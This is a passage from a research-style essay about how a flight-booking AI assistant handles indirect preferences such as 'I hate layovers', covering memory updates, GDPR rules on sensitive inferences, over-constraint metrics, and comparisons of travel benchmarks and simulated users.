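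Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the 25 subject areas. When another model planned what to do from the answers, the omissions mostly didn't make its plans worse, perhaps because it already had the missing information. Nobody has yet tested human readers, but a traveller can't fill in today's fare for S from general knowledge.

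For flights, the assistant can find what the user must know by comparing searches with and without her stored preferences, as it would for an inference made during the booking. It then mentions the $210 saving even if she prefers short answers.

### When the preference changes

Suppose the assistant stored "nonstop only" in March, and in June the user says that one stop is fine. If both remarks are in the model's context, it may use the old one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this stale binding in *When Context Changes*. They tested it by giving models a series of updates to the same item. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it returned an earlier value of the right item.

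Larger models make the same mistake when there is more to track. Guo and colleagues gave two of them logs of 2,048 operations, such as those in a warehouse, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though Opus ran out of output space in 9 others. Both got all 40 right when given only the final state.

Real travellers change their minds far fewer than 2,048 times. On shorter tasks, where a user revised the constraints on a purchase or a schedule, four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts, so a current assistant should have little trouble with one clear correction. Given the results for those 40 final states, the assistant should still replace the old entry when the user changes her mind and show the model only the current one.

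Repeating an old preference can also lead a model to use it again, even when the message says the preference is out of date. In one comparison, moving such a message closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o never did so in either position. This is a reason for developers who use small models to avoid reminders such as "She used to insist on nonstop flights."

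When a model gave an outdated value, its internal state often still contained the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal state of two small models, and on these errors it gave the current value an average probability of over 80%. Shifting the models' attention towards the current value raised accuracy from 5–47% to 81–95% across five small models. This requires access to the model's internals and a program that already has the right value, so a developer with a well-kept preference store has less need of it.

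People often don't announce a change. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions setting up utilities in a new Austin apartment when the assistant's memory lists her as living in Seattle. A traveller may say that her knee operation went well, or that the baby is due in June, without mentioning seats or layovers.

Memory systems handle such hints much worse than direct statements. *MemDerive* (2026) tracked answers that should change as new records arrived. The systems it tested updated 82.4% of answers after an explicit change but only 41.1% after an implied one. The first figure is based on 18 changes and the second on 88, but the gap is wide. The main problem was failing to update, since the systems left 91% to 93% of unaffected answers unchanged.

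*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* proposes checking a draft reply against dated memories and marking each assumption as valid, stale or unknown. If an assumption is unknown, the assistant answers and then asks about it. The method works less well when the draft relies on an assumption without stating it. For example, a list with N at the top relies on the unstated assumption that the user avoids stops. A flight assistant should therefore also check the filters and penalties it sent to the search.

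### Remarks that reveal religion or health

A user who asks for a kosher meal has probably revealed her religion, and one who says she can't climb the stairs to a plane has revealed something about her health. Even a remark about layovers can be sensitive, as when a user says he hates them because he is two years sober and the only place to sit is the bar.

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from storing or otherwise processing data about health, data that reveal religious beliefs and several other kinds of sensitive data, unless an exception applies. The obvious exception for a booking assistant is the user's explicit consent.

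The leading ruling on inferences is OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their interests, and an official body published part of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could often infer the person's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

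The rule may cover data even when the inference drawn from it is uncertain. In October 2024 the same court held that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies counts as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. By similar reasoning, a company could hardly defend storing kosher meal requests on the grounds that some passengers just like the food. The boundary is still unclear, since almost any remark might reveal something sensitive when combined with enough others, but a dislike of layovers on its own seems safe to store.

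The simplest precaution is to store the request without the reason. "Aisle seat" reveals much less than "bad knee", and "prefers nonstop" reveals nothing about sobriety. But some requests, such as a kosher meal or a wheelchair, reveal the reason themselves, so the assistant needs explicit consent to store them. If the remark is about someone else, such as a father who can't climb stairs, the user's consent doesn't replace that person's.

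Asking permission to remember a preference can itself reveal private information. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, recommends permission questions that don't disclose the information they are about. On a shared screen, "Remember the meal choice from this booking?" is safer than "Remember that you keep kosher?", and it still identifies what the assistant would store.

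### A procedure for storing a preference

A stored preference should have a source, a scope, a confidence level and an expiry date. For the Lisbon user, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | She said "I hate layovers" while booking a work trip on 3 March. The assistant inferred a penalty of $200 per stop. |
| Scope | Her own flights, when she travels for work |
| Confidence | High that she dislikes stops, low that $200 is the right amount |
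| Expiry | One year, or sooner if her job, health or family changes |

Recording the source of a preference separates what the user said from what the assistant inferred, as OpenAI's Model Spec also calls for. The record should show whether the user agreed to a lasting rule, because going along with a suggestion once is much weaker evidence of a lasting preference. Some memory systems don't make this distinction. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), LangMem stored proposals as general preferences 79% of the time when the user had carried on as proposed, and 77% of the time when the user hadn't taken the proposal up. Recording the source also helps keep out preferences that never came from the user. Two of Cahyono's five models always saved a line from a web page as if it were the user's preference.

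Models can record the scope of a preference well if the user states it. In a small test in *HabitusMem* (2026), a user said that she had bought jasmine tea for her sister's birthday, and all ten stored memories recorded that the tea was for the birthday. Travellers seldom add "but only when I'm on business", so the assistant should infer the kind of trip the preference applies to, starting with the narrowest scope that fits.

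An assistant's confidence in an inferred preference should change with new evidence, and a developer needs to check that it does. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion that had recorded 402 observations about its users. Its confidence in each stayed at the starting value of 0.3, and it never flagged a contradiction. The program treated two notes as related only if they shared at least three words, so a two-word note such as "hates layovers" couldn't have matched even an identical note.

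How long an entry should last depends on its subject. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* said "one week is enough" for a passing mood, and another complained that the AI still brought up a cold from weeks before. A dislike of layovers probably lasts longer than a cold. A year is a guess, which a developer could improve by checking how often users change or delete old entries.

With these fields in place, the assistant can proceed as follows:

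1. When the booking is finished, keep the inference until the trip is over and then delete it, unless the user agrees to store it.
2. Offer to store it only if she asks, or if she says something similar on another trip. State the scope in the offer: "Shall I remember that you'd rather avoid stops on work trips?"
3. Leave out the reason if it is sensitive, and get explicit consent if the request itself reveals it.
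4. On a later search, compare the new trip with the scope and the expiry date before the model that writes the reply sees the entry. If the trip falls outside the scope, leave the entry out of the ranking.
5. If the entry applies, search once without it, then use it as a ranking penalty and tell her.
6. When she changes her mind, replace the entry. Let her read and delete all of them at any time.

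For the cheap week in Lisbon, the fourth step keeps the $200 penalty out of the ranking, and the assistant can write:

> The cheapest flight is $310, with a 9-hour stop. A flight with a 90-minute stop is $430, and a nonstop flight is $640. I haven't applied your work-trip preference for avoiding stops, but I can if you'd like.

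## Testing whether an assistant does this well

One good booking shows very little about whether an assistant understood an indirect remark. If a user says "I hate layovers" and the assistant lists a nonstop flight first, it may have weighed her dislike against the fares, or it may list nonstop flights first for everybody. To find out which, a developer has to change only the remark and see whether the list changes.

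### Dialogues that differ in one feature

Here are four versions of the Lisbon booking, with the same three flights on sale each time:

| Version | What the user says | What the search needs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "I hate layovers. I won't change planes." | A filter |
| Mild | "I'm not keen on layovers." | A ranking penalty |
| Cancelled | "I hate layovers, but ignore me, I'm just grumbling." | No change |
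| Irrelevant | "My sister hates layovers. She isn't coming, luckily." | No change |

A fifth version leaves the remark out, to show how the assistant ranks the flights when the user says nothing about stops. The assistant should return the same list for the cancelled and irrelevant versions. If it hides S in all four other versions, it is reacting to the word "layovers". If it hides S only in the firm and cancelled versions, it is probably reacting to "I hate" and not to the rest of the remark.

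The test needs many such sets with varied wording, or an assistant could pass by treating "hate" as strong and "not keen" as weak. Some firm constraints should sound mild ("I'd rather not change planes, because I can't manage the walk"), and some weak preferences should sound furious. The fares must also let the developer tell from the booking whether the assistant used a filter or a penalty. If S cost $620, a filter and a penalty of $100 per stop would both put N first. At $430, that penalty would leave S first, but a filter would hide it.

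Several people who didn't write the dialogues should then label what each user meant, with "can't tell" as an option. Suppose six out of ten choose a ranking penalty and four choose a filter. If the developer keeps only the majority label, an assistant that asks the user which they meant loses marks for what is probably the best reply. It is better to keep the split and score close cases separately. Close cases will be common, since people often disagreed in *Implicature in Interaction* even with only three classes to choose from.

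The developer should also record what the assistant inferred, separately from the flight it picked. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstood the traveller but picked a suitable flight by luck would look as good as one that understood. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng et al.) keeps this record as a table of what the agent believes about each traveller.

### Measuring over-constraint

Suppose the test has 200 dialogues, and the assistant, which we can call A, applies a filter in 120 of them:

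| What the dialogue calls for | Dialogues | A applies a filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filter | 80 | 72 |
| A ranking penalty | 80 | 40 |
| No change | 40 | 8 |

Precision is the share of A's filters that were right, which is 72 out of 120, or 60%. Recall is the share of the necessary filters that A applied, which is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Of the 120 dialogues that needed no filter, A filtered 48, so its over-constraint rate is 40%.

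The breakdown is more useful than the overall figure of 40%. Assistant A wrongly filtered results in half of the dialogues that called for a penalty, but in only a fifth of those that called for no change. So it is fairly good at spotting irrelevant remarks but bad at judging how strong a constraint a relevant remark implies.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of dialogues, and firm remarks may be much rarer among real users than in this test. If only 20 of the 200 dialogues called for a filter, 120 for a penalty and 60 for no change, an assistant that behaved the same way would apply 18 filters correctly and 72 wrongly. Its precision would fall to 20%, though its recall and over-constraint rate would not change. Developers who report precision should therefore also report the mix.

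A single accuracy figure can hide over-constraint completely. Suppose that whenever A correctly avoids filtering, it also chooses correctly between a penalty and no change. It is then right in 144 dialogues, or 72%. Assistant B is more cautious and applies only 32 filters, all correct. It uses a penalty in the other 48 firm dialogues. It handles all 80 mild dialogues correctly, along with 32 of the 40 that call for no change, so it is also right in 144.

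To choose between them, the developer needs to know what the mistakes cost. A user's loss is the total cost of the flight she ends up with minus that of the flight that was best for her. Under the earlier figures, a user who ends up on N loses $80 if her remark was mild or $180 if it was idle. A user who won't change planes loses $300 if the assistant buys S. Whenever either assistant uses a penalty, it is $100 per stop, which ranks S first.

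| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Precision | 60% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| Over-constraint | 40% | 0% |
| Average loss if the assistant shows a list | $23 | $0 |
| Average loss if the assistant buys | $35 | $72 |

If the assistant only shows a list, B is better, because a user who needs N can still pick it. If it buys the top flight without asking, A is better, because B puts 48 people on a flight they refuse to take. (The $0 assumes that people choose well from a full list.)

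A third assistant could avoid all these losses by asking a question in every dialogue. If each question costs $5, it would do better than both A and B when buying, but worse than B when showing a list. So the developer should report the number of questions alongside the loss. A filter the user approves in reply to a question no longer counts as over-constraint.

With 120 dialogues, a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a new version with a rate of 35% may be no better.

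### UserBench

Most recent tests replace people with a user simulator, a program, usually a language model, that plays the user. UserBench, which Qian and colleagues released in July 2025, is especially close to the Lisbon booking because its simulated travellers hint at what they want. It covers flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, with 82 preferences and 902 ways of expressing them. A traveller who wants a direct flight may say, for instance, that her schedule is packed and she likes routes with little transit time. GPT-4o plays the traveller, and a conversation goes like this:

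1. The traveller gives only the basics, such as the cities and dates.
2. The agent asks questions. If it asks about something specific on her list, she gives a hint. If it asks whether she has "any preferences for the car", she replies that the question is too vague. After three turns in a row without a useful question, she volunteers a hint.
3. The agent searches. A correct query returns three options that satisfy every preference, ten that break at least one, and five that are absurd or off the subject, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. Every fifth search fails on purpose.
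4. The agent submits an option for each part of the trip. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two suitable ones score 0.8, and anything else scores 0.

The test covered eleven models, with at most 20 turns per conversation. The main version allowed one submitted option for each part of the trip. An easier version allowed several and counted only the best one.

| Model | Score, one option | Preferences revealed | Score, several options | Preferences revealed |
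|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% | 0.710 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% | 0.673 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34% | 0.612 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.210 | 32% | 0.391 | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.209 | 30% | 0.258 | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 22% | 0.411 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.198 | 23% | 0.372 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 29% | 0.182 | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.166 | 25% | 0.283 | 20% |
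| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 20% | 0.234 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 14% | 0.311 | 15% |

GPT-4o's score more than doubled in the easier version although it learned roughly half as much from the traveller, so the gain came mostly from covering more of the possibilities. Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most from the traveller in both versions but came third in each. Extra turns didn't reliably help, because many models spent them repeating themselves or going off topic.

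The scoring rule is a more serious problem for measuring over-constraint. In one example, a flight from New York to San Francisco with a two-hour layover scores 0 because the traveller had hinted at a direct flight. The direct flight is also $50 cheaper, so the agent doesn't have to weigh the layover against the fare. The rule treats a hint as a filter, so an assistant that turned "I'm not keen on layovers" into "nonstop only" would get full marks. Every hint in the test is also supposed to imply its preference clearly, so none is irrelevant. Without dialogues that call for a penalty or no change, an over-constraint rate can't be calculated.

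### Later results with the same travellers

Other researchers have since reused UserBench's travel environment, which they call TravelGym. *AcCoRD*, from August 2026, changed the scoring most. In its 100 travel scenarios, some preferences are soft, so an option that breaks one still earns between 0.3 and 0.7 of the credit. Others are impossible to satisfy, and the traveller offers a fallback only after the agent tells her so. The rest form only when the agent mentions something relevant, as when a traveller learns that one flight includes a meal and decides she wants a meal.

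| Model | Average score | Trips with every preference satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.810 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.802 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.692 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.664 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.609 | 4% |

The last column understates how well agents handle individual preferences. The average trip has about 11 preferences, and an agent that satisfied each one 87% of the time would get all 11 right on only about 22% of trips. The separate scores for each type of preference are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88 on ordinary hidden preferences, 0.93 on soft ones, 0.61 on impossible ones and 0.65 on those that arose during the conversation. The 0.93 doesn't show that it handles soft preferences better than ordinary ones, because failing a soft preference still earns partial credit.

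The test could still miss over-constraint. Each search contains one option that satisfies everything achievable, so an agent that treats soft preferences as filters will still find it. The impossible preferences test this better, because filtering on one leaves no options, much as when N sells out. To catch over-constraint on soft preferences, the test would need trips where the traveller is better off giving one up.

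Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, compared ways of asking. Their agents could ask questions in text, show the traveller a form, or choose between the two. The study, from June, scored task success, the cost of questioning, and how well the agent suited the traveller's preferred style. Forms suited the travellers best in every TravelGym pairing, but the results for task success, on a scale up to 2.4, depended on which model played the traveller:

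| Agent | Simulated traveller | Text | Forms | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o | 1.437 | 1.249 | 1.233 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.365 | 1.416 | 1.514 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | 1.055 | 0.998 | 1.055 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.013 | 0.995 | 0.906 |

DeepSeek did best with text and worst with a free choice when GPT-4o played the traveller, and the order reversed when Qwen did. A developer who had tested with only one of these simulated travellers would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about forms. Ma and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the agent's instructions over several rounds, keeping changes that raised the agent's score. With GPT-4o as the traveller, this raised DeepSeek's score from 1.233 to 1.533, though some of the gain may come from tailoring the instructions to how GPT-4o plays travellers.

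Scores from the same environment may not measure the same skill. The original instructions tell the simulated traveller to be subtle and indirect. *InfoPO* (2026) includes a revised version for which "the goal is clarity, not excessive subtlety". Agents will find the revised traveller easier to understand, but their scores will be a weaker measure of how they handle hints.

### TravelBench and Trip+

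*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TravelBench, a benchmark built from user queries in four months of logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service. It has 500 tasks that an agent can finish alone, 500 that require a conversation, and 100 that the agent can't do with the tools and information available. The user preferences also come from real people, with identifying details removed by Qwen-Plus. GPT-4.1 plays the user and is given these preferences, but the agent has to ask for them.

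| Model | Conversation | Alone | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.8 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2 (September) | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

These six of the fifteen models have very different strengths. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best at conversation but attempted about half of the impossible requests. The September version of Kimi K2 recognised nearly all of the impossible requests but did poorly on everything else. An overall score would be a bad basis for choosing between them. A booking assistant that pretends it can do something it can't may do the user more harm than one that is a little clumsy in conversation.

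The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' work as a test of indirect remarks is how they decided which queries needed a conversation. They ran each query six times with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, and counted it only if the model asked a question every time. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of these labels. But the October 2026 study of models' strategies found that models often act on a doubtful preference without asking, so this method would exclude any remark that both models always misread without asking.

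A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, also does the marking. It grades the assistant's reasoning, use of information, presentation and quality of questions. Its marks differed from people's by about half a point on a five-point scale, only slightly more than people's marks differed from each other's. None of the four marks is for over-constraint, though an assistant that hid every flight with a stop might lose a little on reasoning if the judge noticed.

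*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) separates firm requirements from softer preferences. It tests agents on 153 conversations about trips among 40 Chinese cities. The agent can read a profile of the traveller, and at each turn it must produce a detailed itinerary, ask for clarification, or report that no plan is possible. If it correctly chooses to write a plan, fixed rules check the plan against what the traveller asked for and what the profile implies. Four language models then take the role of the traveller, go through the itinerary one activity at a time, and rate how tiring, rushed or unpleasant it would be.

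Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on firm requirements, at 0.90, but scored only 0.64 on the softer preferences. The simulated travellers' ratings ranged only from 0.476 to 0.518, with GPT-5.4 highest, so they are a poor way to choose between models. It is also unclear how bad a score of 0.5 is. The analysis found pacing problems in 99% of Gemini's valid plans, which could mean that its trips are exhausting or that the simulated travellers are hard to please.

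The plan scores also exclude every turn where the agent chose the wrong kind of response. Qwen3.5-122B chose correctly only 34% of the time, yet its score for softer preferences was nearly the same as Gemini's. This exclusion could hide some over-constraint. If an agent turned a preference into a filter, found nothing and reported that no plan was possible, it would lose a mark for its choice of response, but the results wouldn't show why.

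The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, date from the first half of 2026. The tests include no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, both of which have been tested on PairPref. The scores therefore probably understate how well current assistants would do, though the same scoring rules would apply to newer models.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

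The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, made the assistant's task easier. They tended to supply a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, against 15% for people, and was twice as likely as they were to sound unsure. GPT-4o also plays the traveller in UserBench, so the hints there may be longer, tidier and more polite than those of real travellers.

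Making a user simulator more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models trained to imitate users did no better than ordinary models.

The automatic marking was unreliable too. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a test's official answer is what the user would have wanted.

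The official answers in UserBench are based on what the researchers took each hint to mean. For example, UserBench counts the traveller's remark about her packed schedule as a wish for a direct flight, but if the direct flight leaves in the evening and a one-stop flight arrives by lunch, she might well want the one-stop. Before reusing hints like this, a developer should have other people label them.

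Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers can understate or overstate how well an agent does with people. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers also gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With the Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. Part of the first gap was to be expected, because the researchers had picked those tasks for failing five times out of five, and some would have gone better on a sixth try.

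The agent also worked less well for some people than for others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. A test with one simulated customer would have missed this gap, which seems especially likely with indirect remarks because their wording varies so much. For example, "I can't be doing with layovers" is an ordinary British complaint, but an assistant could easily take it to mean that the user is unable to change planes.

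Both studies gave people a part to play, so they show more about how people talk about someone else's wishes than about how they reveal their own. Every traveller in UserBench starts the conversation with a list of settled preferences. Sun and colleagues found that real travellers often don't, and that the AI tools these travellers tried tended to rush to an itinerary and respond only to what the person had stated. An assistant could learn to do well with settled preferences without learning the travel agents' habit of checking.

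### What a trial with real users would add

A trial should use people who are booking trips of their own, or at least give them a reason to care about the fare. For example, each person could receive a $700 travel budget and keep whatever they don't spend, which makes the $210 difference between N and S real. It could run as follows:

1. Assign people at random to one of two versions of the assistant. One acts on remarks and states its assumptions, and the other asks first.
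2. When someone makes an indirect remark, ask half of them straight away, outside the conversation, what they meant. Ask the other half at the end.
3. Let them choose a flight.
4. Show them every flight on sale, including any that the assistant hid, and let them switch.

The second step gets the label from the user because only she knows what she meant. Asking half of the people early guards against them adjusting their answers to fit the flight they chose, and comparing them with the other half shows whether the early question changed their behavior. The last step measures harm directly. If someone switches from N to S and says she had never seen S, the developer has found a silent filter, and her saving is what the filter would have cost her.

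Implicit confirmation depends on people objecting when an assumption is wrong. A trial would also show how many people do this, and how often real remarks are firm, mild or idle. The 200 invented dialogues can't show that mix, although changing the mix can move A's precision from 60% to 20%.

To have a good chance of distinguishing an over-constraint rate of 40% from one of 30%, each group in a trial needs about 350 people whose remarks call for no filter. To reduce the expense, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For a flight assistant, that smaller set should include plenty of mild and idle remarks, because existing travel tests provide the least evidence about those.
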